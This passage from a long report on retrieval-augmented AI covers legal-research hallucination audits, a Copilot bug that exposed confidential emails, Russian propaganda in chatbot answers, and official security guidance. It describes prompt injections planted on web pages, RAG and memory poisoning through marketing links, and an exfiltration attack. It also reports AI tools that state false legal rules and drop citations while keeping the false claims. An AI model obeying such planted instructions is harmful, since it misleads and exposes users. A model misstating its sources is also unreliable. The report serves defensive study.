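The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, however. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably increased both its accurate answers and its hallucinated ones. The commercial tools had their own instructions and checks as well as their own documents. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more opportunity to contain at least one mistake.

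Access to current law helped with some questions. When one question assumed an outdated deadline for suing over a dismissal, Lexis+ AI pointed out the mistake and cited the section of the law that Congress had since amended. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool were generally good at correcting false assumptions, but so was GPT-4, so retrieval does not fully explain this. A link to a real document also makes an answer easier for a lawyer to check than a model's unsupported statement.

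### One question, four faults

One of the audit's questions was when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not place an undue burden on a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus is viable. The court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The right answer is that the standard no longer applies under the federal Constitution and courts now ask only whether a restriction has a rational basis.

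A tool could fail by retrieving the wrong passages. A hypothetical search for "undue burden" might return true but useless passages about companies that object to handing over documents, because the phrase also appears in the rules on subpoenas. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term.

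A model can also make a false claim when the retrieved passages are good. Ask Practical Law AI did this with the abortion question. It replied that the standard applies to state rules on abortion before viability, and cited three articles. All three discussed the end of the constitutional right to abortion, and the title of one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*.

An answer can also make a correct claim but cite a source that does not support it. Suppose the tool correctly answered that *Dobbs* had ended the undue burden standard, but cited *Casey*. A grader who checked only the claim would pass this answer, even though a lawyer who copied it into a brief would be citing the decision that created the standard as proof that it no longer exists.

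Finally, the tool can accurately repeat a source that is false or out of date. When asked a closely related question about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overruled but that described the *Casey* standard as it stood before *Dobbs*. LexisNexis's own citation checker marked *Reynolds* with a positive symbol because it rates the case, not every statement in it. On the open web, a tool can likewise repeat an honest mistake or a page that somebody has planted.

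That last answer was wrong, but it was grounded in the usual computing sense. Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly, requiring support from law that governs the question. Their definition suits lawyers better, but it means their figures cannot be compared with those of a study that only checks an answer against the retrieved passages.

The faults need different remedies. A better retriever would fix the subpoena example but not Practical Law's answer, because the system had already retrieved the right articles. Software that compares each claim with its citation could catch the error in that answer and the misplaced reference to *Casey*. It would miss the error in the answer based on *Reynolds*, which only a check on whether the law is still current could catch.

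Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this filtering removed the citation but kept the false statement, which made the claims most likely to be wrong the hardest to verify.

The researchers estimated what had contributed to each hallucinated answer by comparing it with the list of documents the tool had retrieved. Multiplying their estimates by each tool's hallucination rate gives the share of all questions affected:

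| Product | Poor retrieval | Inapplicable source | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 7% | 8% | 20% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 6% | 6% | 8% |

An inapplicable source is one from the wrong court, place or statute, or one that a later decision has overruled. One answer can have several causes, so the columns overlap. The companies did not reveal exactly which text the model received, so the causes listed are informed guesses.

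Poor retrieval affected about the same share of questions for all three tools. Westlaw's higher hallucination rate came mainly from reasoning errors, in which the tool found useful documents and misread them. In one answer, it reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they created in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the company being sued. In several other answers, it stated the opposite of what the court had decided. Better search would have done little to improve these answers, but a better model might have helped.

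### The publishers' objections

The first version of the audit, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. LawSites' *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics and Thomson Reuters considered it unfair to compare Lexis+ AI, which is made for general legal research, with Ask Practical Law AI, which is not. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that Practical Law's tool accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the ruling on same-sex marriage, and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. When a law firm's knowledge officer asked Westlaw's tool the same question, it correctly replied that she had not dissented.

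Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the researchers added the tool to the study. The objection was reasonable, but the new results did little to help the company. Westlaw's tool was accurate about twice as often as Practical Law's, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

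Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests had found an accuracy of about 90%. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The company suggested that the audit found a higher error rate because it included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the companies know what their customers ask. The researchers wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested, and a varied set of hard questions is a fair test of that. The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap, because hallucination rates remained high for general legal research, which is what these tools are for. Thomson Reuters did not publish the questions or graded answers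 behind its 90% figure, so outsiders cannot examine the rest of the gap.

LexisNexis objected to the definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that its own analysis had found a much lower rate of hallucination, and that its promise concerned linked citations, which a user can open and read. The researchers replied, convincingly, that under the company's definition a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question would be free of hallucinations. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

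Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, written for Thomson Reuters, prefers "errors" to "hallucinations" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only an invention. This is a fair point, since using one label for both an invented rule and an outdated citation hides how different they are. But the choice of label does not affect how many of the audited answers were wrong.

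Product updates are a harder problem for auditors. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, just after Magesh and colleagues had tested the old one, and Pfeifer said the update addressed many of the faults. The team had already noticed the answers changing while collecting them. They caution that correcting particular mistakes does not show that a company has fixed the underlying weakness. Auditors have to type their questions into the company's own system, so the company could see the questions and tune the product to them. Repeating the audit with the same questions might therefore exaggerate the improvement.

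### A newer test of legal tools

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the Stanford audit predates both publishers' newer products: Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. This suggests that the newer tools still make mistakes, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often.

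The most detailed newer test is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and Vals AI later discarded one question because it was worded incorrectly. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had produced it.

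The specialist products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their citations. When Vals AI combined these marks with a smaller one for presentation, the AI products scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers lost some marks because their shorter answers left out details that were in the reference answers.

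An accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were free of errors. Graders gave each answer up to three points, with two for a correct conclusion that contained minor mistakes or omissions. If 80% of answers earned three points and the rest earned none, the score would be 80%. It would also be 80% if 40% of answers earned three points and 60% earned two:

0.40 × 3/3 + 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.80

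So in one case a fifth of the answers are useless, and in the other more than half need small corrections. Vals AI's score therefore can't be compared with Stanford's hallucination rates to measure how much the technology improved in a year.

ChatGPT had web search on by default, so the test compared retrieval from the open web with retrieval from private legal databases. Its result is therefore not evidence that retrieval no longer matters. The databases led to better citations overall, but ChatGPT's citations scored higher than the specialist legal products' in one category, questions that needed the most recent information.

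All the AI products did poorly on some questions that required understanding the context. One question was whether California law gives a buyer a remedy "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised this as a question about securities and got full marks. The AI products treated it as a question about real estate or failed to find the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%. Misreading a question this way leads to the first of the four faults, because the system searches for the wrong subject and retrieves the wrong law.

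On average, the products scored 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on the rest, though there were only 14 such questions. Vals AI also told the products which jurisdictions to search, so the test probably understates how often they would search the wrong ones when a user does not specify them.

The greatest weakness is who took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI tests products only with the vendors' consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. A company is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores may well be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals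 AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

Magesh and colleagues could publish whatever they found in their legal audit, but had to ask repeatedly for access to one of the main products. Vals AI got access and help from the vendors for its legal audit only by letting them decide whether anyone would see the results.

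## Incidents and manipulation observed in use

The failures documented in everyday use are mostly less dramatic than the attacks in experiments. In early 2026, a coding error made Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise emails that companies had marked confidential. Russian propaganda sites turn up in chatbots' answers, though the largest study found that the answers seldom repeat the sites' claims. Security researchers have found thousands of web pages with instructions for AI systems, and 31 companies that tried to plant advertising in assistants' memories. These are counts of attempts, and none of the researchers confirmed that an attempt had harmed a user.

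### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label an email as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. For some weeks in early 2026, a code error let Copilot pick up labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such a policy. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's notice, which confirmed that Copilot's chat was summarising labelled emails.

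Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, according to Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, and Microsoft's advisory of 3 February gave the cause only as a "code issue". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the inbox appears to have been safe, but Copilot could presumably read whole threads in the other two folders. Sent replies often quote the messages they answer, so Copilot could probably read some of the inbox's contents too.

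Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. By 18 February, four weeks after the first reports, it said the fix was in place worldwide. The fault must have begun before anyone reported it, though some customers will have received the fix well before the 18th. tharunpkarun's *Microsoft says Copilot was summarizing confidential emails without permission* reports that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected.

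Microsoft also stressed that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). This is plausible, since people can normally open their own sent mail and drafts. The permission filter, which checks what the user may read, apparently worked. The failure was in a separate rule about what the software may read.

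That rule still matters because a working label policy keeps the most sensitive emails out of reach of an attack like EchoLeak. The fault could expose those emails to such an attack, and a user might also paste Copilot's summary into a document that has no label. Neither consequence has been reported.

A policy can also leave gaps when it works as designed. On 19 February, Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that it planned to extend label-based blocking in mid-April to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a customer stores them. Until that change, a labelled file's protection depended partly on where it was stored.

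### Why old access rights matter more

As with the shared folder of salary files, an assistant can expose a document without any fault in the software. The chance that an employee sees such a document has two parts:

chance of seeing it = chance of being allowed to open it × chance of coming across it

If someone had saved the board paper on adoption leave in a folder open to all 4,000 employees of the company, the first factor would be 1 for everybody. The second would be close to zero for years, because few people would find the folder. If the company then introduced an assistant and 2% of employees asked it about adoption leave in a year, the paper would enter the context for all 80 of them, because it was the third-best match for that question.

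Nobody changed an access list in this example, and the permission filter gave the right result 80 times. The vendor would have no error to fix, and the administrator would have no alert to investigate. Such exposures are therefore much less likely to become public than a coding error like Copilot's, even if they are more common.

### Pages written for AI answers

Web publishers may want answer services to use their pages, and a trade called generative engine optimisation has developed to help them. Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes it as the craft of making content more likely to be retrieved, cited or summarised. Miller counts more than 50 companies that sell it and cites a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion in 2034.

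Much of what publishers do to influence AI answers is as ordinary as search optimisation. A museum that states its opening hours plainly helps both the answer service and the visitor. A manufacturer that publishes flattering comparisons with its rivals is advertising, and a reader who sees the source can allow for that. Some publishers go further and address the model directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest surveys of such text, describes a website that told AI systems, on 540 of its pages, to treat the page as the authority on its subject and trust no other source. In the most extreme cases, propagandists and fraudsters publish claims they know to be false.

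A retriever ranks all these pages by relevance alone. Miller calls planting false material on the live web "RAG poisoning" and points out that it works immediately, without any change to the model.

### The Pravda network

The most closely studied case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites seem to have very few readers, and The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. This mismatch between output and readership led researchers to suspect that the intended audience was AI systems.

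In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers, and described the network's activity as "grooming" language models.

Articles from the Pravda network could enter a model's training data, or a search component could fetch them when a user asks a question. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found articles from the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. This makes the first route possible, but a text's presence in the archive does not show that a model learned from it. A citation in an answer is better evidence of retrieval.

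In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support the falsehood.

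Fourteen of the citations came in reply to questions taken from NewsGuard and the other 20 in reply to the team's own, equally narrow questions. None came in reply to the three questions about claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. This fits the poisoning experiments, in which a few extra correct passages made attacks much less successful, since a data void has few or no correct passages to counter a false page.

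These averages, however, combine products with very different results. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the 416 answers, so it must have cited a Pravda site in roughly three answers out of ten. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. About a third of the citations that did not support the claim were not harmless either, since they presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

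The team also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for grouping answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it. They acknowledge that their own study is small, and it took place on a single day.

Lawfare argues instead that some of these failures result from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, whereas somebody trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but it makes little difference to users, because a page can fill a data void whether or not its publisher meant it to.

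### Why the measurements disagree

Four further studies appeared in 2026, with headline figures ranging from under 10% to about 70%. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many models would have needed a search to know of them. NPR wrote in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

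Demos, a British think tank, tested how AI models handle claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group and is under EU sanctions. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles and collected 3,000 answers from five models (Euronews, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post, accepts the one-in-six figure but objects that the questions were leading and that Demos did not prove anyone had manipulated the sites to influence AI.

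The highest figure comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI, which studies disinformation, deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. But GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the model went on to question it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. Of those same answers, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented the claim as true, which as a share of all the answers is:

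Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim that Russia had captured the village to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight answers, which ranged from reporting no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact, so a user who asked once could have received either.

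The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), is also the most reassuring. They put 6,000 questions to five models, about three times each, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. They generated some questions from Kremlin propaganda and others from news reports about Ukraine. Even when the question came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with it, and the share was lower for ordinary questions. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

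| Study | Subject of the questions | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False stories spread by the Pravda network | Answers that repeated the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Mostly narrow claims from Pravda sites | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | Answers that supported the claim | About 17% |
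| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Claims in Kremlin propaganda | Answers that agreed with the propaganda | Under 10% |

These results are compatible, because models usually avoid repeating a false claim when good sources discuss it and do much worse when none do. Greene and Shapiro's figures are the best guide to average performance, and GDI's to the worst case. None of the studies sampled real users' questions, so they cannot show how often people run into a data void. If one in 500 questions about the war led to a data void, GDI's rate would add only 0.14 percentage points to the share of answers that repeat a false claim, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would still give many such answers.

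Blocking the sites may help less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13), though 34 answers are too few to be conclusive. The claims may have reached Claude through other sites. GDI also found that one of Claude's two ways of searching produced no citations, so counting only links will miss some of the influence.

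### Instructions on public pages

Some web pages contain indirect prompt injections rather than claims like those in the Pravda network's articles. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of such injections. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so they checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two other sources, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

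The most common purpose of these injections was to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and 3,100 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. About 1,500 tried to improve a reputation, for example by demanding a positive review. Only 13 tried to extract data, and nine of those asked just for the system's own instructions.

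The team also tested whether the instructions worked. They gave 13 models 100 of the pages, each in four formats, and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials when the page was given as plain text, and in about 1% or less when its code or structure was given. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text trials. Commercial models followed it in 0.6% of all their trials and pointed it out in 25%.

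Retrieval systems that index the web often reduce a page to plain text before splitting it into passages, and the injections worked best in plain text. However, about half of the injections were in the headers that a web server sends with a page, which such systems would normally discard. The trials also had a model with no tools write summaries, so they measured whether it followed an instruction, not whether anyone lost data.

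Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts at promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, including a page that never finishes loading. Data theft was rare and crude, and Google's example was a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no starting number, so the absolute increase is unknown.

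Security companies that watch live traffic have found more serious attempts. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, said in March 2026 that its data confirmed active abuse on live websites, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. The targets included systems that summarise pages or review advertisements.

All these surveys probably undercount injections. Common Crawl contains little content from social media or pages behind logins, and a search for known phrases misses new wording and other languages. A site can also show its instructions only to AI systems. An injection in a private email, like EchoLeak's, would not appear in any archive of the public web.

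### Entries planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and add them to later conversations. If M stands for the saved entries, the formula for an answer becomes:

r = G(i + M + D_k + q)

Memory poisoning means getting a false or self-serving entry into M. A saved entry can affect answers on any subject until somebody deletes it, whereas an ordinary injection affects the answers for which the system retrieves it. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes the security analyst David Kasabji's warning that an assistant may act on such an entry weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker.

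Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to manipulate AI assistants for marketing. Their websites offered a button for summarising the page with AI. The button was a link that opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. SearchLeak used the same kind of link to steal data.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The companies needed little skill because free software generates the buttons.

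These figures are counts of attempts and don't show how many people clicked a button, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. It makes clear that its stories of a ruined business and a child exposed to an unsuitable game are hypothetical. But the number of companies is probably too low, because a button on a website is counted only if somebody emails the link.

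Users can usually inspect their assistant's saved entries and delete any they do not recognise. But they first have to suspect manipulation, and a recommendation for a real company with a professional website gives them little reason to.

### What incident databases record

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, but they depend largely on what others have published. The AI Incident Database contains both NewsGuard's report on the Pravda network and a news article about the same findings, so a count of reports would include those findings twice. NewsGuard's report also describes a test, so its inclusion does not mean that a false answer misled a user.

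The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news stories as incidents or hazards. The AI-written summary in its entry on the marketing buttons, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), puts the number of companies involved at over 50. Microsoft had counted 50 prompts and 31 companies, so the summary overstates the number of companies by more than half.

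Missing cases are a bigger problem than duplicates and errors. Before an event can enter a database, someone has to notice it, trace it to the assistant and make it public. Suppose that people notice one harmful event in ten, trace a quarter of those to a retrieved document, and publish a fifth of the ones they trace:

0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.005

Each event would then have a 0.5% chance of leaving a public record. If there were 200 such events, the chance that the databases contained none of them would be 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The percentages are invented, but low ones are realistic for these products because a false answer looks like any other answer, an attack like EchoLeak sends its traffic to an approved address, and a company that discovers a leak of its own files may not be required to announce it.

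## Official guidance and the safeguards it recommends

Security agencies and data protection authorities now publish advice specifically for retrieval-augmented systems. They mostly recommend similar safeguards, such as vetting sources, checking permissions before a search and deleting every copy of withdrawn documents. This advice is expert judgement, so its reliability depends on the evidence behind it. Experiments and vulnerability reports support some of the safeguards, while others are based mainly on general security practice.

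### Three documents with different purposes

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a guide to securing RAG systems, on 17 November 2026. It covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as how a system reaches, selects and uses outside sources. In presenting the guide, ANSSI says that researchers have published attacks on the components of these systems and that attackers have already used some of these attacks, but it names no cases there. ANSSI may well know of incidents that companies have not disclosed, which outsiders cannot assess.

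Integrity, in the security sense, means that nobody has improperly altered the data. This is narrower than correctness. The 2023 leave policy in the adoption-leave example is exactly as the company wrote it, yet an answer based on it would be wrong.

ANSSI's earlier guide, from 2024, covers generative AI in general but leaves out data quality, ethics and privacy. In the English version, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, ANSSI bases its advice on the threats known at publication and tells administrators to validate it on their own systems first. CERT-FR (2026), in an overview of threats from and to generative AI, calls for regular reassessment because attackers and organisations are quickly changing how they use the technology.

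OWASP, an open community best known for its lists of software risks, announced a new edition of its ten main risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection still first (OWASP, 2026). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, this edition is the first to check a vote of practitioners against recorded incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

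Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but the incident record alone would have put it outside the top ten. Sensitive information disclosure apparently came second on both measures. If OWASP had simply averaged the ranks, the results would have been:

prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, or worse

sensitive information disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2

Disclosure would then have ranked above prompt injection, so OWASP must have combined the two measures in some other way or used its own judgement. OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard on prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the databases. That is possible, but the count would also be low if there were few attacks or if nobody noticed them.

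The gap was reversed for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which placed near the top in the incident record. It finished seventh. The incident record fits the audits of commercial products better than the practitioners' vote does, because those products often gave wrong answers even when no one was attacking them.

The entry closest to RAG, on vector and embedding weaknesses, fell from eighth place to ninth. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, explains that the entry covers poisoned search results, extraction of information and poor separation between customers' data. A deployer who read only this entry would miss most of what happened in EchoLeak. That attack combined prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first, with a browser that automatically loaded an outside image. OWASP lists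 the image loading under improper output handling, which it ranks tenth. Blocking the image would have stopped the leak, so safeguards against low-ranked risks can still be urgent.

*Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), issued by the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), applies the principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to a system that one organisation runs on its own computers. Cloud products such as Copilot raise further questions about who is responsible for which part.

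DSK is fairly positive about RAG because a database can enforce rules about who may read what, and nobody can set such rules inside a language model. DSK concludes that an organisation may use RAG even with especially sensitive data, such as health records, if the other legal requirements are met. The argument is sound for storage, but the extraction experiments showed that a model can copy out retrieved private text. The guidance lists membership inference and poisoning as threats, citing the PoisonedRAG experiment, but does not discuss prompt injection.

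### Approving sources and recording where they came from

Approving sources is meant to keep out planted and outdated documents. DSK requires organisations to check regularly that their documents are reliable, current and complete, and advises against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources. It also wants organisations to remove or anonymise personal data that the system does not need.

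Web search usually fails DSK's test, because the organisation would have to ensure that the outside material is lawful to use, suitable and accurate. Applied strictly, the test would make it hard to use a web answer service for anything involving personal data. ANSSI's guide covers how to select and use outside sources, so it assumes that some systems will have them. OWASP goes further and expects models to read untrusted text almost everywhere. Excluding such text is safer where practical, but few companies could run a workplace assistant without it.

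The main drawback of reviewing documents is the staff time it takes. At five minutes each, 10,000 documents take about 833 hours, or roughly five months of one person's work. Nobody can approve emails before they arrive, and in EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved one written by a stranger. ULD's *RAG-Systeme* (2025), a set of slides from the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, is therefore mistaken in listing emails among the internal sources over which an organisation has full control.

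Recording provenance means storing where each passage came from, who could have written it and when it entered the system. This would have helped against ForcedLeak, the attack through a public web form. It also lets an operator find everything from a source that later proves untrustworthy. The record is hard to keep accurate as people copy text. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into the company wiki, the software will probably record the employee as the author.

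According to DSK, a record of the sources used for an answer shows what the model received, but not how it arrived at the answer.

### Checking permissions and separating untrusted text

Checking permissions when a user asks a question prevents the system from retrieving text that the user isn't allowed to read. In *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a developer's article checked against OWASP's new list, Eric (2026) agrees with Microsoft's engineers that the system must run this check before ranking passages by similarity.

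DSK adds that permissions should depend on the purpose of a search as well as the user's identity. For example, an employee who handles both complaints and recruitment should not be able to search applicants' files while answering a complaint. The organisation therefore has to assign the right role before each search, which adds administration and increases the risk of blocking legitimate work.

Providers that serve several customers from one system also have to keep each customer's data separate. *AI in a nutshell 1*, from Bavaria's data protection authority (BayLfD), says leaks to other users of the same model are no cause for concern if the operator strictly separates customers and configures the system correctly. But according to SC Media, attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even when login controls work.

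This could happen through keyword search, which gives rare words more weight. If the engine measures rarity across all customers' documents, the score for an unusual project name may change when another company adds a file that mentions it. A separate index for each customer would prevent this but costs more to run.

Separating trusted from untrusted text is meant to stop a model from obeying instructions in a document. The simplest method is to tell the model which text to trust, but ReversingLabs quotes the security expert Jason Soroko as saying that every such measure lowers the probability of an attack "without reaching zero". DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), a set of mostly binding rules for the French state's use of AI in software development, forbids relying only on instructions to the AI for security. OWASP likewise advises developers never to rely on hidden instructions alone to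 control what a user may do.

DSK does suggest telling the model to answer only from the documents, but for a different purpose, which is to stop it from answering from what it learned in training instead, as models sometimes do. An and colleagues gave their models almost exactly this instruction, and some still wrote harmful advice that appeared in none of the passages. The instruction may improve accuracy, but a deployer can't assume that the model will follow it.

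After EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral recommended keeping outsiders' text out of any context that contains confidential files. This gives stronger protection but makes the assistant less useful.

### Limiting actions, checking answers and keeping logs

OWASP moved excessive agency, its term for giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, from sixth place to third. Only unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that run up computing costs, rose further. OWASP's general advice is to design the system so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". For a RAG product, this means blocking automatic requests to outside addresses, giving the model only the tools it needs, and asking a person to approve consequential actions. DINUM similarly requires limiting the risk from an agent's actions, including by running the agent in an isolated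 environment.

These limits make a product less convenient. Users lose images and links from outside sites, and people who have to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading what they approve. The limits can also fail, as they did in one of the ReLeak attacks.

Output checks run last, so they can catch failures that earlier steps missed. Software can look for private data, unapproved links or claims that the cited passages do not support. No check catches every failure, and each one adds time and sometimes blocks a good answer.

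Logs help an operator find out how a failure happened, but they do not prevent it. To investigate a wrong answer, the operator needs to know who asked the question, which passages the system retrieved, which version of each it used and what the model replied. DINUM's rules also bar AI agents from altering logs, because attackers may try to hide what they did.

However, detailed logs create a second collection of sensitive data. ULD's slides point out that a system records a question even if it does not answer it, so an employee who asks the company assistant about treatment for addiction may leave a permanent record. The law firm Osborne Clarke's article on the German guidance, *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), recommends minimising logs, which conflicts with the needs of a security team. Storing passage numbers instead of the passages is a partial compromise,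 but the log still shows who asked what, and an investigator may be unable to reconstruct an answer after someone has deleted the original text.

### Deleting a refund policy from every copy

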